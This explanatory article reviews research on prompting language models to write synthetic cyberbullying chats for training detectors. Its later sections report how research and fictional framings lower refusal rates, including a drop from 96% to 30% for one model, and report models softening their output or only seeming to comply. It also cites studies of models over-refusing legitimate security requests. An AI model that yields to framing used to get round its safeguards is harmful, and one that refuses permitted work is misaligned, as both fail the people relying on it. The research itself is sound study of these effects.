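# Generating synthetic cyberbullying conversations with role-based prompts

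## Why researchers ask language models to write cyberbullying conversations

Cyberbullying is intentional, repeated aggression online in which the aggressor has more power than the target. Since about 2009, computer scientists have tried to build software that recognises it in text. Such software learns from examples, but real examples of teenagers bullying one another are hard to obtain. Some researchers therefore generate examples with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They describe a group of fictional pupils, give each one a role such as victim or bully, and ask the model to write the group's conversation.

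### What counts as cyberbullying

The three-part definition of cyberbullying (intent, repetition and an imbalance of power) comes from research on bullying in schools. *Automatic Detection of Cyberbullying in Social Media Text* (Van Hee, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) explains why each part is harder to establish online. A written message carries no tone of voice or facial expression, so a reader may take offence where the writer meant none. Power may come from technical skill, anonymity or the victim's inability to get away, rather than from size or age as in a playground. Repetition is harder to judge because a single humiliating post can do lasting damage if other people share it. For these reasons, some researchers no longer require repetition or a power imbalance. Van Hee and colleagues use a looser working definition that covers any aggressive or hurtful content that someone publishes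 online against a victim.

Estimates of how common cyberbullying is vary widely, partly because researchers disagree about what to count. Van Hee and colleagues cite one survey in which 11% of Flemish secondary pupils had experienced online bullying in the previous six months, and another in which 72% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had encountered it at least once in a year. Differences in age, country and question wording also explain some of the gap.

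Annotators, the people who label text for research, commonly mark each message as harmful or harmless, but a single message can't show repetition or reveal who holds power over whom. In an invented example, a girl has told her class chat that she will sing at the school concert, and a classmate writes, "Can't wait to hear you on Friday!" If the rest of the chat is friends wishing her luck, the message is kind. If three classmates have instead spent the week sharing a clip of her singing a wrong note, and she has twice asked them to stop, the same words are mockery and continue a campaign against her. A filter that looks for rude words would pass the message in both cases.

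Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2025) argue in *SynBullying* that most existing datasets label posts in isolation, and that software trained on them misses indirect aggression and escalation. This is much of their case for collecting whole conversations.

Cyberbullying conversations also involve bystanders. *BullyBench* (Verma, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes enablers, who encourage the bully; defenders, who take the victim's side; conciliators, who try to settle the matter; and silent bystanders, who only watch. Most of the datasets used to study generated conversations include only a victim, bullies, bully supporters (the enablers) and victim supporters (the defenders). Silent bystanders are almost absent from any collection of text because they write nothing, even though a large silent audience may make an attack more humiliating.

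### Detectors and the shortage of real conversations

A detector is a program that reads a message and decides whether it is harmful. The simplest kind checks for words on a list, and it fails on the concert message and on anything else that hurts without swearing. Most researchers use supervised machine learning instead. People label a large number of messages, the program adjusts itself until its own labels agree with theirs as far as possible, and the researchers then test it on messages it has not seen. Van Hee and colleagues built a detector of this kind that reached an F1 score of 64% for English and 61% for Dutch, well above a keyword filter. (The F1 score combines two quantities: the share of flagged messages that really are bullying, and the share of all bullying messages that the program flags.)

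A cyberbullying detector can help moderators on a social network decide what to look at first, and it can also run on a child's phone. Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic vs. Gold*, work with a company that wants to check the messages a child sends and receives and warn parents of imminent danger. Such a detector has to be small and work on the way children write to one another, so someone has to find suitable examples to train it on.

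Real cyberbullying conversations are hard to collect and label. Much cyberbullying happens in closed groups, as Kazemi and colleagues point out, and the ages people give on public sites are unreliable. A researcher who wants children's private messages needs consent from their parents, who may not have the interest or time to consider it. Public posts are easier to gather, but the great majority contain no aggression, so a large sample yields few useful cases. Researchers then have to pay annotators to read the material, which can distress them. Teenagers' slang also changes quickly, so even a good collection becomes outdated.

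Few public datasets contain multi-turn conversations annotated for abuse. *CyberAgressionAdo-Large* (Ollagnier, Cabrio and colleagues, 2025) surveys them. Two of those it lists record people talking to chatbots, and another reconstructs discussions between Wikipedia editors. The only group chats between adolescents in the survey come from role-play, in French and in Italian.

### Conversations written by people

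Van Hee and colleagues gathered the best-known corpus of real posts from ASK.fm, a site where users put questions to one another. It contains 113,698 English posts and 78,387 Dutch ones, with detailed labels for the writer's role and for threats, insults and other forms of bullying. Under 5% of the English posts and about 7% of the Dutch contain bullying. Verma and colleagues object that ASK.fm is semi-anonymous and outdated, that nobody can verify which of its users were young, and that it offers no real-time exchange. They also cite a role detector trained on this corpus that scored an F1 of zero on enablers, meaning it correctly identified none of them.

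Role-play avoids the problem of access. For *CyberAgressionAdo-v1*, Ollagnier, Cabrio and colleagues (2022) worked with 142 pupils aged 16 to 18 in three French high schools. Each group received a scenario about homophobia, obesity, religion or ethnic origin, which a sociologist had helped to develop from interviews and case studies in French schools. The pupils acted it out in an online chat for 45 minutes. Young researchers outside the room always played the victim. Another researcher monitored the chat to make sure everyone followed the rules, and a sociologist returned a couple of weeks later to discuss the experience with the class. The first version of the corpus has 19 conversations, and the enlarged 2025 version has 36, with 5,789 messages from about 243 participants.

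Ollagnier and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the "temporal characteristics" of their 45-minute role-plays prevented them from showing cyberbullying as such, and they labelled the material as online aggression and hate instead. A session of that length is long enough for several attacks on the same person but not for a campaign that lasts for weeks. The same problem affects any role-play that begins and ends in one session, and it would affect a model's imitation of one just as much.

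Results on the French corpus also suggest that the social side of the task is hard. In *Addressing Antisocial Behavior in Multi-Party Dialogs Through Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025), the best detector overall scored 0.718 at recognising abuse and 0.606 at analysing bullying behaviour, but only 0.286 at identifying which participants were on the same side.

Ollagnier and colleagues support the use of acted bullying as evidence by citing earlier linguistic research, which found role-play a more valid record of how people use language than interviews or questionnaires. Verma and colleagues are less satisfied, writing that few researchers have checked whether such scripted exchanges are realistic, and that asking minors to simulate abuse may distress them or make abuse seem normal. The French precautions partly address the concern about minors, but they mean that adults write the victim's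 lines.

### The authentic dataset and its limits

Studies of generated conversations mostly compare them with a different role-play, which Rachele Sprugnoli and colleagues published in 2018. Pupils aged 12 and 13 from three Italian classes took part, in WhatsApp groups of about ten. Each group had one victim, two bullies, three or four bully supporters and three or four victim supporters. Every conversation started from one of four scenarios, which Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, summarise:

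| Scenario | What sets off the conflict |
|---|---|
| A | A shy boy invites his class to watch him dance ballet |
| B | A high-achieving pupil reports classmates who brought cigarettes to school |
| C | A parent's intervention leads teachers to set everyone more homework |
| D | A video of a shy pupil dancing awkwardly spreads online |

Researchers use the English translation, which has ten conversations and 2,192 messages. Expert annotators gave the messages detailed labels such as threat, insult or exclusion. Kazemi and colleagues reduced these labels to harmful and harmless, with 664 messages (30.3%) counted as harmful. The papers on generated data call this collection the authentic dataset. It is authentic only in that people wrote the messages, which do not come from real incidents.

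One reason to be cautious about using the role-played conversations as a benchmark is that the pupils knew they were acting. Nobody's standing in the class depended on the outcome, so they may have held back or exaggerated. The researchers also assigned the roles in advance, including two bullies per group. A model given the same roles will therefore reproduce some features of the original conversations, regardless of how accurately it represents teenagers' behavior.

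The messages in this dataset are also translations from Italian. The professional linguists who translated them tried to preserve the tone, but slang and sarcasm are hard to translate. An Italian-speaking expert on bullying reviewed 130 of the translated messages and found no critical errors, but 11 had a misleading choice of words. Researchers compare generated text with this dataset on vocabulary, among other things, so some of the difference they measure may arise because the dataset is Italian children's speech in translation, while the model writes native-sounding English.

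The collection is also small. It has 2,192 messages, but those in one chat share their speakers, topic and running jokes, so for many purposes the sample is ten conversations. The scenarios are also unevenly represented. In the portion that Kazemi and colleagues set aside for training and validation, 863 of 1,753 messages come from the ballet scenario and only 103 from the one about homework. A generated dataset that closely matches these figures resembles the way a few Italian classes acted out quarrels, most often one about a boy who dances. We can't tell from this dataset whether the generated conversations also resemble real bullying.

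### From recombined data to language models

Researchers were making artificial bullying data before language models could write a convincing chat. Van Hee and colleagues mention several studies that compensated for the rarity of bullying posts by creating extra examples of them, or by discarding some of the other posts, until the two classes were closer to balance. This helps a program learn from the cases it has but adds no new situations.

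Two projects from 2024, both described by Kazemi and colleagues, went further. Ejaz and colleagues created fictional users and randomly assigned them messages from existing collections of aggressive and non-aggressive text. They then counted an exchange as cyberbullying if it passed set thresholds for intent to harm, repetition and whether the two users were peers. This method follows the formal definition of cyberbullying more closely than most labelling schemes do, but because the messages are assigned at random, they do not respond to one another. Pérez and colleagues generated profiles instead of text. They fitted a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different facts depend on one another, to a survey of minors. They then used it to generate fictional young people, each with demographic traits and answers to 15 yes-or-no questions about online risk. These profiles suit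 the educational game they were made for, but they cannot be used to train a detector of harmful messages.

A large language model can write a conversation in which each message responds to the ones before it. The model learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and it generates text by doing so repeatedly. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, so a researcher can specify the participants, the quarrel and the length. No child has to take part, and additional conversations cost little. *SynBullying* presents the method as an "ethically safe alternative" to collecting data from people, partly because it spares annotators some exposure to abuse. That benefit has to be weighed against the risks of producing abusive text in quantity.

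Developers also give their models safety training, which discourages replies that could cause harm, and a request for a conversation in which teenagers torment a classmate resembles what this training teaches a model to avoid. Sometimes the model refuses the request, and sometimes it complies but writes something milder. A refusal is easy to notice, but a softened conversation can enter a dataset without anyone noticing that the bullies are too polite, because it has the right participants and format.

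When Kazemi and colleagues made *SynBullying*, the models they used occasionally refused. OpenAI's GPT-4o also wrote conversations much less toxic than the pupils' role-play, which they attributed to its safety training. Safety training does not affect every model equally, however, and xAI's Grok-2 wrote more aggressively than the pupils had.

Three projects supply most of the evidence on how well the method works. In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, Kazemi and colleagues generated conversations with GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Meta's Llama 3.3 and tested whether detectors trained on them could recognise harmful messages in the authentic dataset. *SynBullying* is a public collection of 120 conversations, 40 from each of the same three models, with labels for every message. *BullyBench* compares conversations from Llama 3.3 with translated role-play, real exchanges from Instagram, and a new set that 12 Irish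 teenagers aged 15 and 16 helped to write, working one at a time so that none had to act out a quarrel with another. All three projects involve the ADAPT Centre at Dublin City University and share several authors. The models they used date from early 2025 or earlier, and later models may well refuse more or less often, or write differently when they comply.

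## How a role-based prompt produces a group conversation

The prompt behind *SynBullying* is one paragraph of ordinary English with two blanks, one for a scenario and one for a short label for the kind of problem the scenario raises. Kazemi and colleagues reused the template from *Synthetic vs. Gold* and filled the blanks with the four scenarios from the Italian role-play, which gave them four prompts. They sent these prompts repeatedly to all three models to produce the dataset.

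### What each part of the prompt controls

The prompt opens by presenting the task as research, with a statement that the conversations will help with cyberbullying detection. It then lists eleven pupils: one victim, two bullies, four victim supporters and four bully supporters. This is slightly larger than the Italian groups, which had about ten members. The list fixes each pupil's side before the conversation starts. The sides are almost even, with six pupils against the victim and five, including the victim, on the victim's side. The bullies therefore gain little power from numbers alone, and any real imbalance has to come from the scenario or from what the model writes. The prompt gives the pupils role codes instead of names, and no personalities, friendships or past.

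The scenario supplies the grievance, and the label beside it names the underlying issue, such as gender and sport in the ballet scenario. Unlike the ballet scenario, the homework and dance-video scenarios say that classmates already tease the victim from time to time, so the model starts from a pattern of repeated behaviour. The scenarios are also dated, since the dance video appears on Musical.ly, which merged into TikTok in 2018. In 2025 the models were therefore writing about teenagers on a platform that no longer existed under that name.

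Kazemi and colleagues also ask for realistic dialogue with strong language and at least 100 messages. The amount of swearing therefore partly reflects the instruction, and we can't treat it as the model's own estimate of how teenagers talk. They tell the model to number the messages, which gives it a running count as it writes and lets the researchers label individual messages later.

Each message has a tag giving its writer's role, such as second bully or third victim supporter, so researchers don't have to work out the roles afterwards. But the tag records only the role that the prompt assigned. If a bully supporter apologises halfway through the conversation, the apology is still tagged as a bully supporter's message, and a program that learns roles from these tags will learn it as an example of supporting a bully.

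The prompt ends with an instruction to use different topics and perspectives in each conversation. This instruction can have little effect if each conversation comes from a separate request, because the model then has no access to the conversations it wrote before. In that case, the differences among the 16 ballet conversations from one model would come mainly from chance. A language model usually picks each next word at random from the likely candidates, so the same prompt gives a different text each time, but the texts may well share a plot.

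Kazemi and colleagues tried a basic template on a development set (material set aside for adjusting a method), read the conversations the models produced, and revised the prompt to make them more relevant and consistent, repeating this until they were satisfied. Their judgement was qualitative, so another team could follow the same steps and end up with a different prompt. Revising a prompt this way may also make the conversations closer to what the researchers already expect bullying to look like. However, all three models received the same template, which makes it easier to attribute differences between their conversations to the models.

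### How much the models wrote

Of each model's 40 conversations, 16 are about ballet and eight are about each of the other scenarios. These quotas copy the proportions of the authentic dataset, which has four conversations about ballet and two about each of the others. When a model refused, Kazemi and colleagues sent the prompt again until they had all 40.

GPT-4o wrote 4,770 messages, Grok-2 wrote 3,960 and Llama 3.3 wrote 3,300. The counts that Kazemi and colleagues give for each scenario in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* yield the following mean numbers of messages per conversation:

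| Scenario | Pupils | GPT-4o | Grok-2 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ballet | 269 | 96 | 100 | 81 |
| B: cigarettes | 287 | 115 | 95 | 78 |
| C: homework | 65 | 98 | 100 | 87 |
| D: dance video | 206 | 191 | 100 | 86 |
| All | 219 | 119 | 99 | 82.5 |

The generated conversations are at most about half as long as the pupils', and their length seems to depend more on the instruction than on the quarrel. Grok averaged exactly 100 messages in three of the four scenarios, which suggests that it wrote up to the 100-message minimum and stopped. Llama fell short of the minimum on average in every scenario. GPT-4o's overall average is higher, mostly because of the dance video scenario, and across the other three it averaged 101. The pupils' ten conversations vary much more in length, and one has fewer than ten messages. A real quarrel can end almost immediately, but a model told to write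 at least 100 messages has to keep it going. Grok and Llama partly made up for their shorter conversations with longer messages, which averaged about 16 words and punctuation marks, compared with about eight in the pupils' messages.

The quotas match the role-play in the number of conversations per scenario, but not in each scenario's share of the messages. The homework scenario accounts for 6% of the pupils' messages and for between 16% and 21% of each model's. Ballet accounts for 49% of the pupils' messages and for between 32% and 40% of the models'. A comparison that pools all the messages therefore also compares two different mixtures of topics. If pupils use more sexist insults in a quarrel about ballet than in one about homework, a model could produce fewer such insults overall just because less of its text is about ballet. Researchers could avoid this by comparing one scenario at a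 time, but three of the four comparisons would then depend on only two role-played conversations each.

### How BullyBench varies its prompts

*BullyBench* gets its variety from the prompts. Verma and colleagues started with 15 vignettes, short descriptions of online bullying taken from earlier research. They paired each one with ten phrases, written by young people, about how the incident might spread, for instance through reposts, comments or screenshots. They ran each of the 150 combinations once, so every prompt differed from the others in the incident or in how it spread. The *SynBullying* list, by contrast, contains the ballet invitation 16 times in the same words.

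Verma and colleagues chose Llama 3.3 because it scored well on an instruction-following test and because they could run it on their own machines, which kept the data private and the process under their control. Of the 150 runs, 134 produced a conversation.

Their prompt is also much more detailed. It describes how a person in each role behaves, names the social media platform and its features, and explains how to use the platform's language, imitate group chat interactions and vary the shape of messages. Participants have usernames as well as roles. The prompt also calls for harsher language, more profanity and more signs of distress as the conversation goes on. Every conversation must have exactly 50 messages, half the minimum in *SynBullying* and less than a quarter of the pupils' average.

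BullyBench's planned escalation makes it more likely that something happens within 50 messages, but it limits what researchers can learn from the conversations, because the prompt requires them to grow steadily nastier. The *SynBullying* prompt leaves the order of events to the model, so its conversations can at least provide evidence of how a model portrays the course of a quarrel. Steady escalation may also be unrealistic, since hostility in the pupils' role-play rose and fell and was lowest near the end.

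Varied prompts don't guarantee varied conversations, so Verma and colleagues checked for repetition. They used a small language model to turn each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. For vectors *a* and *b* this is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Messages by people in the same role scored between 0.2 and 0.4. The conversations for each type of vignette scored below 0.69. The researchers also counted exact duplicates. Only two vignettes had more than 15, with 21 repeated messages from victims in one case and 19 from bullies in the other.

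These figures rule out the worst outcome, in which a model writes nearly the same chat ten times. Ten conversations of 50 messages make 500 messages for a vignette, so 21 duplicates are about 4% of the total, and some repetition is natural when victims keep telling people to stop. It is harder to say whether a cosine similarity of 0.69 is low, because ten groups of teenagers chatting about the same incident would also produce similar conversations. Their score would be the sensible comparison. Cosine similarity may also miss a repeated plot. If the victim protests, a friend steps in and the bully backs down in every conversation, the wording can differ but a detector trained on them would still learn only one story.

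### One writer or several

In both projects a single model writes the whole conversation as a script, including the bully's insult, the victim's reply and the friend's defence. Each new word depends on everything before it, including the list of roles, so the model can use information that the characters should not have. In an invented example, the boy in the ballet scenario has just invited his class, and a girl who has not yet spoken asks, "What time does it start?" A real boy would have to guess whether she was interested or was planning to come and laugh. The model writes his answer using the girl's assigned role, so he may thank her or snap at her with unjustified confidence.

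The alternative is to give each participant a separate agent, meaning a copy of a model with its own instructions, and to let the agents reply to one another. Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, built a simple version for a neighbouring problem, in which a fraudster on a professional network tries to talk someone into revealing confidential information. They write the two replies at turn *i* as

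*A*ᵢ = F(*C*ᵢ₋₁, *G*) and *V*ᵢ = H(*C*ᵢ₋₁, *P*),

where *C*ᵢ₋₁ is the conversation so far, *G* is the attacker's goal and *P* is the victim's personality. Both agents have the conversation to work from, but *G* appears only in the attacker's formula and *P* only in the victim's. The attacker has to infer from the replies whether the victim is trusting or suspicious, and the victim has to infer what the attacker wants.

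Kumarage and colleagues generated 1,350 conversations in this way, each limited to ten turns. In 450 of them, they removed the malicious goal but kept the attacker's assumed identity as a recruiter, journalist or funding agency, which produced harmless conversations that resemble the harmful ones. *SynBullying* has no equivalent because its prompt always calls for bullying, so all its harmless messages come from conversations with a victim.

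Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Attention*, built a simulated social network on which cyberbullies, victims and bystanders are separate agents, each with motives, weaknesses and a backstory drawn from research on people in that position. In a hazing scenario, for example, the bully torments newcomers partly because older members once did the same to him, and the victim goes along with it for fear of exclusion. Only some of the bystander agents have information about what happened earlier. The network was meant to let people practise speaking up, and the 34 adults who joined it, aged 18 to 34, could comment publicly, send private messages or do nothing.

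In this simulation, the bully's reactions depend on how the participant approaches them. In one scenario, a student posts an embarrassing photo of a friend without realising that this is harmful. The student's agent deletes the photo only if the participant both explains the harm and accepts that it was unintended. If the participant accuses the student of bullying on purpose, the agent posts another photo, and the victim becomes more withdrawn. Yang and colleagues wrote these conditions in advance, based on earlier research, so the agents are less free than they may appear. Unlike a script by a single author, the conversation still depends on a participant who has not read these conditions.

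Surprise, misunderstanding and silence are common in real group chats, but they are difficult to produce in a single script and easier in a simulation with several participants. A script can contain a surprising turn, but the same model then writes everyone's reaction to it. It can contain a misunderstanding only if the model decides that someone should misread a message whose meaning is already settled. In the simulation, people misread the situation without being told to. Three of the 28 participants who used the later versions mixed up who was who, for instance by taking the victim for the bully, and stayed confused for more than half an hour, even after exchanging private messages with several agents.

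Silence is even harder to put in a script. In the generated part of BullyBench, 0.83% of the messages come from silent bystanders. A separate agent can have the option of not replying. *A Piece of Theatre* (2024) describes an educational tool in which one simulated pupil has instructions to ignore the bullying and comment only on the original post, in this case about a ballet recital. Commenting without mentioning the attack is a realistic way of staying out of it. Yang and colleagues could observe actual silence because their participants were human. All six users of the first version scrolled past the bullying without noticing it. The eight users of the second version noticed every incident, but only one of them posted a public comment.

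The people produced the confusion and the silence, so we should be careful about crediting these results to the agents. A simulation with only agents might show much less of either. If one model plays every part, the agents share its vocabulary and its assumptions about how quarrels go, even if their instructions differ greatly. Agents in most simulations of this kind also still take turns, whereas people in a real group chat often type at the same time, and an answer arrives under the wrong message. A simulation would need some sort of clock to reproduce that.

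### Hostility from roles, and the cost of separate agents

The best evidence on how agents treat one another without human participants comes from *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024). The study paired an agent playing a prison guard with one playing a prisoner who wanted either an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The set-up follows the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which students played guards and prisoners and the guards became abusive. The researchers varied the personalities, goals and background information to make 200 scenarios across five models, and ran each scenario ten times. In every conversation, the guard sent ten messages and the prisoner nine.

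Hostility appeared even when neither agent had a personality and the instructions gave only the roles, the goals and the setting. Compared with a guard with no personality, an abusive guard raised the share of toxic messages by about 25 percentage points, and a respectful guard lowered it by about 12. The hostility without personalities suggests that the word "bully" in a prompt may produce a good deal of behaviour even if the researcher adds no description. However, a prison is an unusually strong cue, and the models' training data probably included many accounts of the famous original experiment, so the result may not fully apply to a class chat about homework.

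Separate agents did not reliably react to each other in this study. Campedelli and colleagues used Granger causality tests to check whether one speaker's earlier messages improved predictions of the other's next message, compared with using only the other's own earlier messages. No more than a quarter of the conversations in any scenario gave a significant result. Nineteen messages are very few for this kind of test, so the tests could have missed weak effects. Still, the finding counts against the assumption that two agents will produce a genuine exchange simply because they are separate. Hostility tended to stay level or to peak early and decline, and it grew in only a minority of scenarios. Agents that are not told to escalate may not produce the escalation that BullyBench's prompt specifies.

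The researchers also measured how often such conversations break down. They counted a conversation as failed if an agent spoke out of turn or slipped into the other's role, as when the prisoner started talking as the guard. The failure rate was 1.5% for Command-r, 13% for Llama 3, 37% for Orca 2, 73% for Mixtral and 90.5% for Mistral, and the researchers dropped the last two models from their analysis. These were open models from 2024 or earlier, and current models probably keep to their roles much better. But a bullying simulation would be harder for them, because it has eleven roles to keep apart instead of two.

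Running eleven agents also takes more computation. A single request can produce a script of 100 messages, while separate agents need at least 100 requests. Each agent has to process the conversation so far before it replies, so the agents process earlier messages 4,950 times in total. They also need a rule for who speaks next. A guard and a prisoner can alternate, but eleven teenagers do not speak in rotation. If the program offers every agent the chance to speak or stay silent before each message, the number of requests rises to 1,100. A refusal partway through is also more awkward than one at the start, because it leaves a conversation in which one participant has dropped out of character.

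None of these studies runs the same cyberbullying scenario both as a script and with separate agents. *SynBullying* and BullyBench use scripts throughout, Yang and colleagues combine agents with human participants, and the guard and prisoner conversations do not involve teenagers. Comparing the existing results would not show which method is better, because the projects also differ in their models, scenarios and conversation lengths. A fair test would give one model the ballet scenario and the same eleven roles, once as a script and once as separate agents, and compare both sets of conversations with the pupils' own.

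## What changes when the prompt says the task is research

Kazemi and colleagues say they framed the *SynBullying* task as academic work to encourage the models to produce harmful content in a safe, research-driven setting. In their template in *Synthetic vs. Gold*, a single sentence presents the task as research, and the next adds a fictional framing by describing the conversations as role-play by teenagers.

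Neither paper compares the template with a version that omits the opening statement of purpose, so we don't know how often the models would have refused without it, or whether the dataset could have been made at all. For evidence, we have to look at studies of other sensitive requests.

### Why a stated purpose could matter

A moderator can use a list of insults about a classmate's dancing to test a filter, but a bully can send the same insults to the classmate. The model can't observe how the list is used, so it can only respond to signs of intent in the request.

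A stated purpose is one such sign, and Bayes' rule shows how much it should count:

odds of research after the statement = odds of research before it × P(statement | research) / P(statement | misuse)

If half of all researchers mention their purpose and one in twenty people planning misuse falsely claims to be doing research, the claim makes the odds that a user is doing research ten times higher. If people planning misuse learn that the claim works and half of them start making it, it no longer changes the odds. The claim's value as evidence can therefore change after a developer has finished training the model.

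Language models' refusals depend on something like a judgement of the user, though the models do not carry out this calculation explicitly. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model whose internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) they could read and change. They trained a tool to compress these activations into a summary of what the model infers about its user, including whether the user's intentions are benign or adversarial. Using only the user's position on the scale from adversarial to benign, they could predict whether the model would refuse, with 88% accuracy across 390 prompts.

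The researchers then edited the model's inference about the user's intent towards benign, leaving the harmful requests unchanged, and the refusal rate fell from 98% to 62%. Random edits of the same size had a much weaker effect, and changing the user's inferred gender had about the same effect as a random edit. Inferred intent therefore affects whether this model refuses, although it still refused most of the requests.

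Telling a model about the user differs from editing its activations, however. Holmov and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise user traits from explicit statements in a prompt. It scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on traits the model inferred during natural conversations. A sentence announcing a research project may therefore change the model's internal state differently from a conversation in which the user behaves like a researcher.

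### Evidence from other sensitive requests

The closest test of a truthful statement of purpose comes from computer security. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests for help from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which US student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the last two of which also wrote conversations for *SynBullying*. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 21.8% of requests when the student mentioned being on the defending team or taking part in an authorised exercise, and 11.6% otherwise.

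Students may have explained themselves more often when they wanted something sensitive, which would produce this pattern even if the explanation had no effect. Campbell and colleagues therefore removed the explanations, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. The published rates imply that only about 130 requests contained an explanation, so the drop is only about eleven replies. The researchers also describe rephrasing the *refused* requests, some of which might have succeeded if resent unchanged. By the same arithmetic, the highest refusal rate in the paper, 50% for requests that combined an explanation with terms such as "exploit", comes from about ten requests.

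These figures are too weak to establish that honest explanations backfire, but they are evidence against assuming that explanations reliably help. Campbell and colleagues suggest that an explanation may draw attention to how sensitive a request is. They also suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of being a security researcher with misuse, because people who want to get around safeguards often make them falsely. In terms of Bayes' rule, the model would then be acting as if the ratio were below one.

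A fictional framing had a much larger effect in *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which generated text for training hate speech detectors. The researchers sent each of three commercial models 3,400 direct requests and 3,400 requests that presented the text as educational fiction and described a character who would speak it.

| Model | Refused direct request | Refused fictional request |
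|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.2% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 87.7% |

The fictional version changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the educational purpose contributed. The character description or the fiction alone might have produced the same result. The effect also varied greatly between models, and Claude 3 Haiku still refused seven requests in eight.

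A model may refuse a request even when it recognises a good reason to help. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests for help breaking rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In 57.5% of cases, they engaged with why the rule did not deserve obedience, but often still did not help.

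Results from early 2025 may also be a poor guide to newer models. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study of hate speech and added more recent models. Given the same 1,836 prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS wrote no hateful texts, while Mistral-Instruct, an open model from another company, wrote 1,253. The two OpenAI models each declined about 83% of the prompts. Half of the prompts asked for positive or neutral statements, so each model must have declined at least 600 of those. Two-thirds of all the prompts included wording designed to get around safeguards, which may itself have triggered refusals. The newer models may be more willing to write a quarrel between fictional pupils than a hateful statement about a group, but a research framing that GPT-4o accepted could still fail with its successors.

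### Effects on what the model writes

Refusal rates don't measure the quality of the accepted text. In the full *PersonaHate* dataset, GPT-4o-mini accepted 70.5% of the prompts, but a panel of six automatic judges classed only 3.6% of its texts as hateful, compared with 18.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang and colleagues had asked for positive views in half of the prompts, so both hateful shares should be well below 100%. But even if GPT-4o-mini accepted every positive prompt, 29% of its texts were answers to negative ones, and at most about 12% of those answers counted as hateful. The corresponding limit for Llama is about 38%.

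This difference suggests that GPT-4o-mini often softened its text instead of refusing. The size of the difference is uncertain because the paper reports higher hate rates for GPT-4o-mini elsewhere (6.8% or 21.3%, depending on where the character descriptions came from).

Some replies only appear to comply. After removing open refusals, Zhang and colleagues used a second filter to find texts that contained disclaimers or discussed prejudice in the abstract instead of giving the character's words. This filter caught a further 8.6% of outputs overall and 14% of Claude's. A generated class chat could contain similar text that a search for common refusal phrases would miss, such as a pupil explaining the school's anti-bullying policy or a closing note about where to find help.

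A research framing might encourage such writing. Language models produce text that suits its context, and texts about cyberbullying detection include academic papers and annotation guidelines, which tend to use clear examples. If the prompt's first sentence mentions detection, the model may therefore write textbook bullying, with open insults, an immediate protest from the victim and friends who respond as an adult would want them to. It may write fewer messages like "Can't wait to hear you on Friday!", which hurt only because of what came before. This hypothesis is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

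The *SynBullying* conversations don't show whether the research framing affected what the models wrote. Victim supporters wrote 43% of the messages in GPT-4o's conversations, compared with 32% in Grok's, 31% in Llama's and 29% in the pupils' role-play. All three models received the same research framing, so the framing alone can't explain why GPT-4o's share was so much higher. The framing may have interacted with GPT-4o's safety training, or it may have had no influence.

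Yang and colleagues framed the task differently for their simulated social network. They used a template that tells the model to play a named user and sound like that character rather than an AI. The agent that posts the embarrassing photo, for instance, is told it is acting just for fun. A bully who sincerely thinks a cruel post is a joke may be harder to write when the prompt has already labeled the conversation as bullying.

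### An experiment to separate the two effects

Researchers could give several models the same scenarios, roles, requested length and language instructions, and change only whether the prompt opens with a research purpose, a fictional purpose or no purpose. A fourth version, opening with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, would show whether any change comes just from a longer prompt.

Researchers would need to test several wordings of each stated purpose, because with only one they could mistake an effect of phrasing for an effect of purpose. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that refusals on a task about offensive language varied with the phrasing of the prompt, and that many models refused more often when the prompt did not specify the form of the answer.

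The scenarios should also vary in severity, since a framing can't change the refusal rate for a quarrel so mild that every model accepts it or so extreme that every model refuses. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) is a useful example, with 300 requests at five levels of harm, from safe educational questions to clearly harmful demands, and two paraphrases of each. It sorts replies into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. In the bullying experiment, replies that comply but add a disclaimer should have their own label, as they do in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025).

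Testing several models matters because they refuse at different rates and in different ways. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models complied fully or partly with 21% of unsafe requests overall, but the rate ranged from 8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 38% for a version of Qwen3-32B. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 tended to refuse sensitive requests directly, whereas Claude models more often gave at least some explanation.

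The experiment would have to be much larger than *SynBullying*, which has 40 conversations per model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 21.8% and 13.7%, researchers would need about 350 independent requests for each combination of framing and model. They would send each request once and keep every reply, because re-prompting would hide the refusal rate.

The researchers would then record any disclaimers in the accepted conversations and remove them, since a note about research would reveal which prompt the model had received. People who know neither the model nor the framing would rate the conversations, for example on how harmful each message is, how much the defenders contribute and whether the bullying depends on context.

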